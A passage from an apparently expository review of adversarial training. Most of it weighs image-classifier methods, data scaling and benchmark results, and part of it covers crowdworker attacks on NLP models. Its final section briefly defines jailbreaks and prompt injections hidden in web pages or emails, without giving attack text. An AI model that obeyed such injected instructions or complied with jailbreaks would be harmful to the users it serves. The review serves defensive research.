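With cross-entropy, single-step ATTA was about 15 times faster than standard PGD training and more robust. Reusing stored attacks explains only part of the speed-up. The ten-step version does as much searching per image as standard PGD but took a third of the time, probably because Zheng and colleagues trained for only 40 epochs. Cutting the new steps from ten to one made training about five times faster again, roughly in line with the drop from 11 passes to 2.

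The accuracy gain is also uncertain, and less dependable than the saving in time. Shorter training can itself raise robust accuracy by avoiding robust overfitting. With TRADES, single-step ATTA's robust accuracy was two points lower than the standard method's. The tests used PGD and two other attacks, but not AutoAttack, which came out later.

These experiments show that, after the early phase of training, an attack from the previous epoch is a good starting point for a new search. Every reused attack received at least one new step before the model trained on it, so the experiments do not show that a developer could skip that step.

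### Attacks written by people

For some tasks, people attack a language model by writing sentences meant to make it fail. They cannot write a new attack before every training update, so they work in rounds, and the developer has to decide how often to update the model they attack.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied this choice over 20 rounds. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote statements about ten paragraphs from old books, and different workers took part in each of three groups:

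- no model, where workers simply wrote statements;
- a fixed model, where workers saw its predictions and earned a bonus for each valid statement that fooled it;
- an updated model, with the same bonus, which the researchers retrained after each round on everything that group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total, and one round for all three groups took about a day. Other workers checked the labels, which left 7,684 statements from the group with no model, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the updated-model group. The researchers trained the same starting model, a version of RoBERTa, on each set. For the test, they and five other specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without a model, and removed 21 that people found unclear.

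After 20 rounds, the model trained on the updated-model group's statements made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on statements written without a model. The model trained on the fixed-model group's statements ranked between them, and all three pairwise differences were statistically significant. The updated-model group had the fewest valid statements, so its advantage did not come from having more data. Workers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate throughout, while the updated model became harder to fool.

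The order was different after the first four rounds, when statements written without a model gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy with those statements then levelled off, while accuracy with the adversarial statements kept rising. Wallace and colleagues found that statements written against the updated model were more varied in wording and grammar and had fewer superficial clues to the label.

A larger experiment that used only fixed models had less encouraging results. For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool the model BERT, questions that would fool the model ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. The 741 writers worked from the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, and each group produced about 50,000 questions. The study took seven months and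 cost about $50,000.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the same number of questions per passage in all three training sets. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set included those three, the second included three random questions by writers trying to fool BERT, and the third included three random ordinary questions. Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

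| Training questions | Test questions that fooled BERT | Ordinary test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| Written without a model | 42.9% | 74.4% |

Most of the gain on difficult questions came from asking people to try to fool the model. Training only on the questions that succeeded added 1.2 points on difficult questions but lowered scores on ordinary ones by 4.6 points. On adversarial questions from an earlier project, RoBERTa trained on the successful attacks also scored 6 to 9 points higher than RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions. But on 12 datasets from other sources, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that adversarial questions offered no clear benefit when the test data came from elsewhere.

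The two studies' results may differ partly because of the amount of data per passage and partly because only one study updated the model. Kaushik and colleagues never updated the models that people wrote against, and their BERT training sets had about three questions per passage. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 valid statements per paragraph and tested on the same paragraphs. With that much data, even statements written against a fixed model eventually gave better results than ordinary ones. A developer who can run only a few rounds would probably do better to collect ordinary examples.

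## Experiments: attacking only some examples, or attacking some less hard

Training on an image attacked with ten-step PGD takes 11 forward-backward passes, compared with 1 for an unaltered image, so attacking fewer images could save a lot of computation. Some attacks may also be wasted, because no attack in the perturbation set fools the model on the easiest images, and training on the hardest ones may do little to improve its performance on new images.

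### Choosing which images to attack

Ye and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the images. The first uses the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label:

M(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

For each batch, the procedure draws a quarter of the images at random, with probabilities proportional to 1/|M(x)|. A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. An image with a margin of 0.5 is about ten times as likely to be drawn as one with a margin of 5. Because the formula ignores the sign, an image the model gets badly wrong, with a margin of −5, is also unlikely to be drawn.

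The second way uses gradient agreement. If g(x) is the parameter gradient for one image and ḡ is the average over the batch, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

a(x) = g(x) · ḡ / ( ‖g(x)‖ ‖ḡ‖ )

Images with a higher score are more likely to be drawn, and those with a negative score are never drawn. The score takes more computation than the margin because it needs a gradient for each image, and an ordinary backward pass returns only the combined gradient of the batch.

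For the first two epochs, while the scores are still unreliable, both methods choose images at random. The training loss is the average loss on the attacked images plus a multiple of the average clean loss on the whole batch. Ye and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using 40-step PGD as the test attack.

| Images attacked in each batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
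| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| Random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| Quarter chosen by gradient agreement | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |

Choosing by margin did slightly better than attacking every image and ten points better than choosing at random. On MNIST the differences were smaller. Robust accuracy was 91.25% with margin selection, 91.14% with full PGD and 88.98% with a random quarter.

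Training time fell by much less than the number of passes. Searching for attacks on a quarter of the images takes 2.5 passes per image in the batch, the clean loss takes 1 and the loss on the attacked images takes 0.25, for a total of 3.75 instead of 11. But training time on CIFAR-10 fell only 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes. Ye and colleagues call this nearly a twofold reduction, but half the original time would be about 128 minutes.

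The accuracy figures are also open to doubt. Ye and colleagues write that they tested with AutoAttack but report no AutoAttack results. Their network with no adversarial training kept 11.55% accuracy under their test attack, whereas a strong attack usually leaves such a network close to zero. The random quarter baseline is also suspiciously weak, with clean accuracy seven points below full PGD even though it trained on far more clean images.

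### A second test of margin selection

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), who developed AGAT, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, attacking a fifth of each batch, and found that using the margin gave no advantage. They tested with 50-step PGD and averaged three runs.

| Images attacked in each batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
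|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.46% | 0.00% | 3.25 min |
| Random fifth | 71.44% | 31.95% | not reported |
| Fifth chosen by margin | 73.56% | 31.92% | 99.94 min |
| Fifth chosen by AGAT | 74.40% | 38.49% | 16.13 min |
| All | 73.87% | 36.09% | 18.73 min |

Margin selection was four points less robust than full PGD and took five times as long. Computing a margin needs only a forward pass, so the extra time probably comes from the implementation.

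Asante and colleagues object to the margin because it reflects the network's scores only at the image itself, and those scores can change quickly nearby. Suppose one image has a margin of 2 and an attack can lower it by at most 1, while another has a margin of 6 that an attack can lower by 9. The margin rule gives priority to attacking the first image, but only the second is vulnerable.

AGAT instead makes a randomly altered copy T(x) of each image, for example by flipping it or erasing a patch, and measures how much the network's scores change relative to the change in the image:

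s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖ / ‖x − T(x)‖

It then attacks the images with the highest values. Asante and colleagues prove that s(x) never exceeds the network's greatest sensitivity near x, but the proof assumes that the altered copy is also near x. A mirrored photograph differs from the original by far more than 8 brightness levels in most pixels. The score therefore measures sensitivity to flips and erasures, which may or may not correlate with sensitivity to small attacks.

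AGAT's lead of 2.4 points over full PGD is promising, but the networks were probably undertrained. Ordinary training reached only 83.5% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The timings are also hard to interpret. Full PGD took 18.73 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 36.63 on CIFAR-100, though both datasets have 50,000 training images of the same size. AGAT took about 16 minutes on each. The researchers did not test with AutoAttack.

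### Never attacking part of the training set

Ye and colleagues' procedure makes a new choice for every batch, so over a whole training run it may still attack nearly every image at some point. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, fixed the choice before training began, and the model never saw an attack on the remaining images. They ranked the images by entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

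H(x) = −Σ p_j(x) log p_j(x)

where p_j(x) is the probability that the network assigns to label j. With two labels, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The predictions came from an ordinary network, and Losch and colleagues averaged each image's entropy over versions of that network saved throughout its training.

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they attacked the most uncertain images first and limited each change to a Euclidean size of 0.5. The AutoAttack results are therefore not comparable with those for the usual per-pixel limit.

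| Images attacked, out of 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 25,000 | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 50,000 | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking a fifth of the images gave 86% of the robust accuracy obtained by attacking all of them, and attacking half gave 96%. Clean accuracy was higher when the model trained on fewer attacked images. With 10,000 attacked images, switching to the TRADES loss raised robust accuracy to 62.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 87.4%.

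Which images were attacked mattered less than how many. Attacking the easiest images first was clearly worse, but a random choice did about as well as attacking the hardest first, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class part of ImageNet. Losch and colleagues suggest that variety among the attacked images matters more than how close they are to the boundary between labels. Measuring difficulty in two other ways gave similar results to using entropy.

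Random selection also saves the time needed to rank the images. With seven-step PGD, attacking half the images takes an average of 4.5 passes per image, compared with 8 for attacking all of them. If the ranking requires first training an ordinary network for just as long, the total rises to 5.5.

Robustness also spread to classes that were never attacked in training. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the pictures of cats, robust accuracy on the other nine classes rose from about zero to 37.8%. Attacking only cars raised it to 17.1%. Attacking cats protected trucks better than attacking cars did (53% against 35%). In general, attacking classes that were harder for the ordinary network protected the other classes more.

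However, with the usual per-pixel limit, attacking only the hardest 10% of images left robust accuracy at 0% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacking the easiest 10% or a random 10% did not have this effect. Losch and colleagues compare this collapse to catastrophic overfitting. Using more, smaller PGD steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) describes a method that ranks training images by running a quick, simple attack on each one, then uses adversarial training only on the vulnerable ones. The reported training time is 2 to 3.5 times shorter, with comparable robustness.

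### Choosing after the attack

These methods all save time by skipping searches, but the procedure in *Adversarial training with informed data selection* attacks every image with 20-step PGD. It then updates the model on only the half of the attacked and clean versions with the highest loss.

This saves very little. Each image takes 20 passes to attack, and its two versions take about 2 more for the update. Leaving out half of the backward computation in the update saves at most about two thirds of a pass out of 22, or 3%. The measured time over 200 epochs fell by 2%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds.

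The effect on accuracy was more useful: in the original CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy rose slightly and robust accuracy hardly changed. Most of the selected images were attacked ones early in training, and the share of clean ones grew later without a preset schedule. The rule can fail if it keeps too few images. When Asante and colleagues reduced the share of images kept from 30% to 20%, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.7% to 44.7%.

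### Stopping the search early

Instead of choosing between a full attack and none, a developer can attack every image and vary the strength. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the model gets the image wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the number of steps for image i as

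tᵢ = min( (first step at which the model is wrong) + K, T )

where T is the usual maximum and K is a small number of extra steps, set to 2 in the experiments there. If T is 10 and the model makes its first mistake after three steps, the search stops after five. Training on that image then takes 6 passes instead of 11. If the model never makes a mistake, the search runs for all ten steps.

The argument for stopping attacks early is that full-strength attacks are too hard for a model that has only begun to learn. They push images of one class deep into the region the model assigns to another, so attacked images of different classes mix together. With early stopping, attacks start weak because the model makes mistakes after a step or two, and they become stronger as the model improves and the searches take longer. Early stopping also works with other losses, including TRADES.

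Friendly training deliberately gives up part of the min-max objective, because the image it trains on may have a much lower loss than the worst one in the perturbation set. Ye and colleagues warn that a related early-stopping method may attack hard images too weakly and so limit how robust the model can become. The time saved also shrinks as training goes on, because a more robust model needs longer searches.

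### Giving some images more weight

Another group of methods attacks every image at full strength but changes how much each one counts in the update. The best known is MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), which Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its loss for one image is

−log p_y(x + δ) − log( 1 − max over j ≠ y of p_j(x + δ) ) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) )

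The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the second penalises a high probability for any single wrong label. The last term is similar to the stability term in TRADES, but MART multiplies it by one minus the probability of the correct label on the clean image. The term therefore almost disappears when the model gives the correct label a very high probability on the clean image, and counts nearly in full when the model gets that image wrong.

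*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* proposes a similar loss that uses this probability on the attacked image instead. The difference matters for images that are easy to classify when clean but not under attack. If the correct label's probability falls from 0.9 on the clean image to 0.3 under attack, MART weights the stability term by 0.1, while the newer loss weights it in proportion to 0.7.

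MART's advantage over TRADES depends on the attack used to test them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that MART had 59.05% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, slightly above the 58.46% for TRADES. Under A³, a stronger attack that adapts its starting points to the model, MART had 52.19% and TRADES 54.08%, so a developer who tested only with PGD would have picked the less robust model.

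Geometry-aware reweighting, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2021, had a similar problem. It counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the model misclassify an image, and gives more weight to images that need fewer steps. Friendly training uses the same count to stop the search. The method did very well under PGD, but Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues found later in 2021 that its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack first multiplied the network's scores by a constant. As with the rescaled model that Croce and Hein tested, part of the apparent robustness came from a poorly scaled attack.

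### Giving the hardest images less weight

Lee and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the model got them wrong during training, and removed the hardest 10,000. Robust accuracy under A³ rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

They argue that the model can resist attacks on the hardest images only by memorising them. They trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and one without. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those images and the second 0%. Some of this gap comes from how they picked the images, since a model that never trained on them is likely to get them wrong. A further experiment, which trained on only the 10,000 hardest or only the 10,000 easiest images, is more convincing. With ordinary training,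 the hardest images gave 77.6% clean accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the easiest. With adversarial training, the hardest gave 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% for the easiest. This fits the collapse that Losch and colleagues saw when they attacked only the hardest tenth.

Removing images requires a cut-off, and the best one depends on the dataset and the attack radius. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image and soften the labels of the hard ones, a method they call difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS). Normally the training target gives the correct label a probability of 1. DPLS keeps that probability for the easiest image and lowers it for the others in proportion to their difficulty. If the hardest image gets 0.8, an image halfway along the difficulty scale gets 0.9, and the other labels share the remaining 0.1. Memorising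 a hard image then reduces the training loss by less.

The table compares DPLS with standard PGD training, with removing the hardest 10%, and with softening all labels by the same average amount.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under PGD | CIFAR-10 under A³ | SVHN under PGD | SVHN under A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% | 52.88% | 35.20% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 56.18% | 52.56% | 55.52% | 40.87% |
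| All labels softened equally | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% | 66.20% | 38.44% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% | 76.53% | 42.01% |

DPLS raised robust accuracy on both datasets under both attacks, with almost no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and hardly any extra computation. On SVHN, however, the gain was 23.7 points under PGD and 6.8 under A³, which shows how misleading PGD can be for methods of this kind.

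The arguments for giving hard images more weight and for giving them less can be reconciled, because "hard" covers two kinds of image. The model classifies some correctly until an attack changes them slightly, and training on those attacks can improve the decision boundary. It keeps misclassifying others even without an attack, perhaps because they are unusual or mislabelled. Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, and robust accuracy barely changed, so those images seem to have contributed little to robustness.

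### Making several attacks and keeping some

*Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) makes m attacks on each image at once and then selects which to train on. To spread out the attacks' starting points, it divides the allowed range of change for each pixel into m equal slices and gives each copy of the image a different slice. With m = 4 and ε = 8, one copy's starting change for a given pixel lies between −8 and −4, another's between −4 and 0, and so on.

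They tried three selection rules:

- keep one attack per image, namely the smallest change that fools the model, or the largest change if none does;
- keep every attack that fools the model, which can mean several for one image and none for another;
- apply the same test to the attacks and the clean images together, and keep everything the model gets wrong.

The table shows robust accuracy under 50-step PGD for a large network trained with ten-step PGD and ε = 8.

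| Dataset | Standard PGD | Smallest successful change | All successful attacks | All errors, clean images included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.33% | 46.39% | 49.61% | 48.34% |
| SVHN | 51.64% | 50.78% | 59.38% | 60.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.23% | 25.76% | 23.44% | 22.27% |

Keeping all the successful attacks helped on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but lowered clean accuracy by a little over one point. On CIFAR-100 it lowered robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues think the rule discards useful images from CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. Most of the benefit seems to come from the selection rather than the starting points. In a test at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, selection alone raised robust accuracy from 30.7% to 32.5%, and adding the special starting points raised it to 33.4%.

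The extra attacks make training slower, but by less than a factor of m, because a graphics processor handles the copies together and fewer attacks succeed as the model improves. With the single-step method N-FGSM and m = 4, a training step took about twice as long as usual.

These gains need a stronger test before a developer relies on them. Wu and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and they report the best robust accuracy each model reached on the test set during training, which tends to overstate robustness. Their models also make less confident predictions than standard ones, so a sensible first check would be a test that rescales the scores, like the one that exposed the weakness of geometry-aware reweighting.

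## Comparisons of published models: more data and larger models

In 2020, the most robust CIFAR-10 network trained without outside images had 57% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ε of 8. By 2024 the record was 74%. Developers hardly changed their training attack in those years, and most of the gain came from more and better training images, together with larger networks and longer training.

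### Robust overfitting

More images help partly because adversarial training badly overfits small datasets. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter trained networks on PGD attacks for much longer than usual. The loss on attacked training images kept falling, but accuracy on attacked test images eventually began to drop. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, it began shortly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100 of 200.

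The table compares each network at its most robust point with the same network at the end of training. The test attack is PGD, with ε = 4 for ImageNet and 8 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
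| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly on the three smaller datasets, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the decline in robust accuracy. The ImageNet figures at the end of training are noisy, with a standard deviation of about nine points for robust accuracy.

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in single-step training, shows up even on the training images when the network is tested with a stronger attack. Robust overfitting appears only on new images, and it appears under the same attack that the network trained on. A better search for loss-maximising attacks during training would therefore not obviously cure robust overfitting.

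The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that does best on held-out images. Holding out 1,000 images was enough to get within 0.2 points of the best robust accuracy on the test set. Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, masking patches of the training images and blending pairs of images, but none of these clearly beat early stopping. Adding 500,000 extra images did, raising the best robust accuracy of a small network from 53.3% to 59.8%.

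### The record on CIFAR-10

Those extra images came from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They took 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection and used robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier supplies the labels. This beat the best earlier results by more than five points. Correct labels for the extra images mattered little, since on SVHN they removed the labels from an extra set of house numbers and got within one point of the gain from using the true labels.

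MIT later withdrew the Tiny Images collection because it contained offensive pictures. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with images from an existing diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures in many small steps. The diffusion model had learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated images, and the robust network trained on attacked versions of both real and generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model that generates images of a requested class, so no classifier had to label them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) worked out how to divide a compute budget between network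 size and training images.

| Model | Extra images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without extra images, 2020 | none | WRN-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% | no estimate |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 2 × 10²⁰ |
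| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller | 300 million generated | WRN-82-8 | 93.1% | 71.6% | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest | 300 million generated | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | over 10²¹ |

WRN stands for Wide ResNet, a common image network, and the two numbers give its depth and width. WRN-70-16 has 267 million parameters, about seven times as many as WRN-28-10. Compute is in floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications a computer performs. Apart from the last row, these are rough estimates from a rule that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their own training runs:

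compute ≈ 7,822 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images processed, counting repeats. Wang and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, so D is 100 million, and 7,822 × 267 million × 100 million is about 2 × 10²⁰. The rule includes the cost of the attack. With ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, an update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

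Reading down the table is misleading because the rows differ in several ways. The first and third rows use the same network, but Gowal and colleagues also trained for ten times as many epochs. With one million generated images and only 400 epochs, they reached 63.6%. An earlier version of that network had reached 65.9% with real extra images.

The comparison between Gowal and Wang is much better controlled, because both used WRN-70-16, the same batch size, 2,000 epochs, the TRADES loss and ten-step attacks. Wang and colleagues used half as many generated images, but from a better generator, and achieved 4.6 points higher robust accuracy and 4.5 points higher clean accuracy than Gowal and colleagues.

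### Changing only the data

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping everything else fixed. They trained each WRN-28-10 network in the table below for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, so all the networks used the same amount of computation.

| Generated images | Clean accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
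| 50,000 | 85.5% | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 87.5% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 89.5% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 90.6% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 90.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 images. The best robust accuracy rises by ten points, and clean accuracy also rises. Five runs with one million images varied by only about 0.1 points, so the ten-point gain is far larger than chance variation.

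The gains flatten after one million images, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. Short training is another likely reason. About 70% of each batch was generated, so a run that processed 20 million images drew only 14 million from the pool of 50 million, and most of the pool went unused. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. But without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

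The quality of generated images matters as well as their number. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. With one million images from the same diffusion model, cutting the number of generation steps from 20 to 5 raised FID from 1.8 to 35.5 and lowered robust accuracy from 63.4% to 57.8%.

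FID does not fully predict robust accuracy, though. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on a million images from each of five generators. Robust accuracy was 60.7% with the diffusion model but 58.2% with StyleGAN2, which had the better FID. Even blurry colour patterns drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class gave 55.4%, compared with 54.4% without extra images.

Gowal and colleagues argue that a generator trained on 50,000 images can still add to them because its images fill gaps between the originals. Using features from a separate network, they found each new image's nearest neighbour among the training images, test images and other new images. For images made by blending two training images, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. For the diffusion model's images, it was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often, so the model was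 producing images much like ones the classifier had not seen.

Clean accuracy results suggest that a shortage of data causes part of the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones and uses a clean accuracy of 95.3% as the reference for WRN-70-16. The 2020 model trained without extra images is ten points below that figure, and the model of Wang and colleagues is two points below. The reference comes from a similar but smaller network trained without generated images, and ordinary training might benefit from them too, so the true loss of clean accuracy could be larger.

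### Changing only the attack

Experiments that change only the training attack or loss mostly show smaller effects, provided that the attack is reasonably strong to begin with.

Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from new training algorithms. One of these algorithms, TRADES, had reached 56.6% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, apparently a clear improvement on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues pointed out that the TRADES model had been stopped early, while the PGD model it was compared with had trained to the end. When they stopped PGD training early too, it reached 57.7% with the same kind of network and the same test attack. Similarly, BETA's advantage over PGD shrank when each method kept its best saved model.

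With one million generated images, Wang and colleagues varied β, the weight that TRADES gives to the worst-case term. Raising it from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1%. Raising it to 8 lowered both slightly. Robust accuracy varied by about one point across these values of β, compared with ten points when the amount of data varied.

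Training against a weak attack reduces robustness. Rice and colleagues' best single-step model reached 46.3% accuracy under PGD, while ten-step training reached 53.3% on their smaller network and 56.8% on the larger. Newer single-step methods have closed most of that gap, as the FastAT results showed. Developers therefore need an effective attack, but making it more elaborate has improved robustness much less than adding data has.

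Gowal, Wang and Bartoldson all used ten-step attacks in their main experiments, so a longer search does not explain their gains. A further experiment could measure how much robustness a network would lose if it trained on 50 million generated images with only one or two attack steps. Plentiful data might make up for the weaker search, or it might give the network more opportunity to exploit that weakness.

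### Scaling laws and a ceiling

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted several to more than 230 combinations of network and dataset, with 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million generated images. One of them is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where the constants A, B, E, α and β come from the fit. (This β is unrelated to the one in TRADES.) The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on the FID of the images, so better images lower the predicted loss.

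For high-quality images, the fitted law implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, the network should be about nine times larger and the number of images about eleven times larger. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training run. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images, and gained 0.9 points. Their data were also slightly better, so the gain may not be due entirely to the allocation. Another of their models trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%.

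Scaling alone soon becomes impractical. The largest model used at least five times as much compute as the smaller one and gained about two points of robust accuracy. The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the largest model used.

Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to avoid. AutoAttack fooled the largest model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify the attacked versions. They could not reliably recognise the original object in 727 of them, some of which clearly showed another class. Without those 727 images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. Assuming people can classify all the images the model got right, average human accuracy would be about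 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

That study is very small, and its human participants knew what they were testing. But it also raises a problem for min-max selection, because preliminary results suggest that training attacks can produce such images. The example with the highest loss may then have the wrong label, which the usual perturbation set allows at ε = 8.

### The leaderboard in 2026

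The record has changed little since. When Bunzel surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, its newest entries dated from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest model ranks first on CIFAR-10, and their smaller one ranks third. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Wang and colleagues' model fifth.

The second entry, MeanSparse, shows why RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It suppresses small variations in the internal features of the already trained first-place model. This raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack adapted to the added step lowers it to 73.1%, slightly below the original model. Bunzel uses only the AutoAttack figures and so still lists MeanSparse as the most robust.

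Recent methods that supplement training on generated data have brought small gains. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal features as an additional training signal. This raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9% and its clean accuracy from 92.4% to 93.2%.

On ImageNet, by contrast, 29 of the 30 entries in Bunzel's survey used no extra training data. ImageNet already has more than a million training images, and generated images helped little when Gowal and colleagues tried them, raising robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3%. The survey's top entry at ε = 4 applies MeanSparse to Swin-L, a large adversarially trained network, and reaches 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy.

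Larger networks seem to help on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested many of the RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. In the XCiT family, robust accuracy rose from 43.1% with 26 million parameters to 47.0% with 46 million and 49.6% with 104 million. But a ConvNeXt network with only 29 million parameters scored 50.1%, and two versions of the same Swin-B network scored 38.8% and 53.1%. Design and training recipe can matter more than size, although each figure is uncertain by about three points because there were so few images.

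Rankings like these cannot separate the effects of data, network and compute, because leading entries often differ in all three. They are even less informative about the effect of replacing min-max selection with direct sampling, because the leaders on both datasets started from adversarially trained networks, and the CIFAR-10 models use generated images as starting points for the search for loss-maximising attacks.

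## Experiments with language models: fixed prompts, live search and perturbed embeddings

Developers train language models against two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model helps instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate. Attackers can usually try each request many times and need only one success, so rates from tests with different numbers of tries are not comparable.

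Searching for fresh attacks as the model changes is much harder in text than in images.

### Why the search is harder in text

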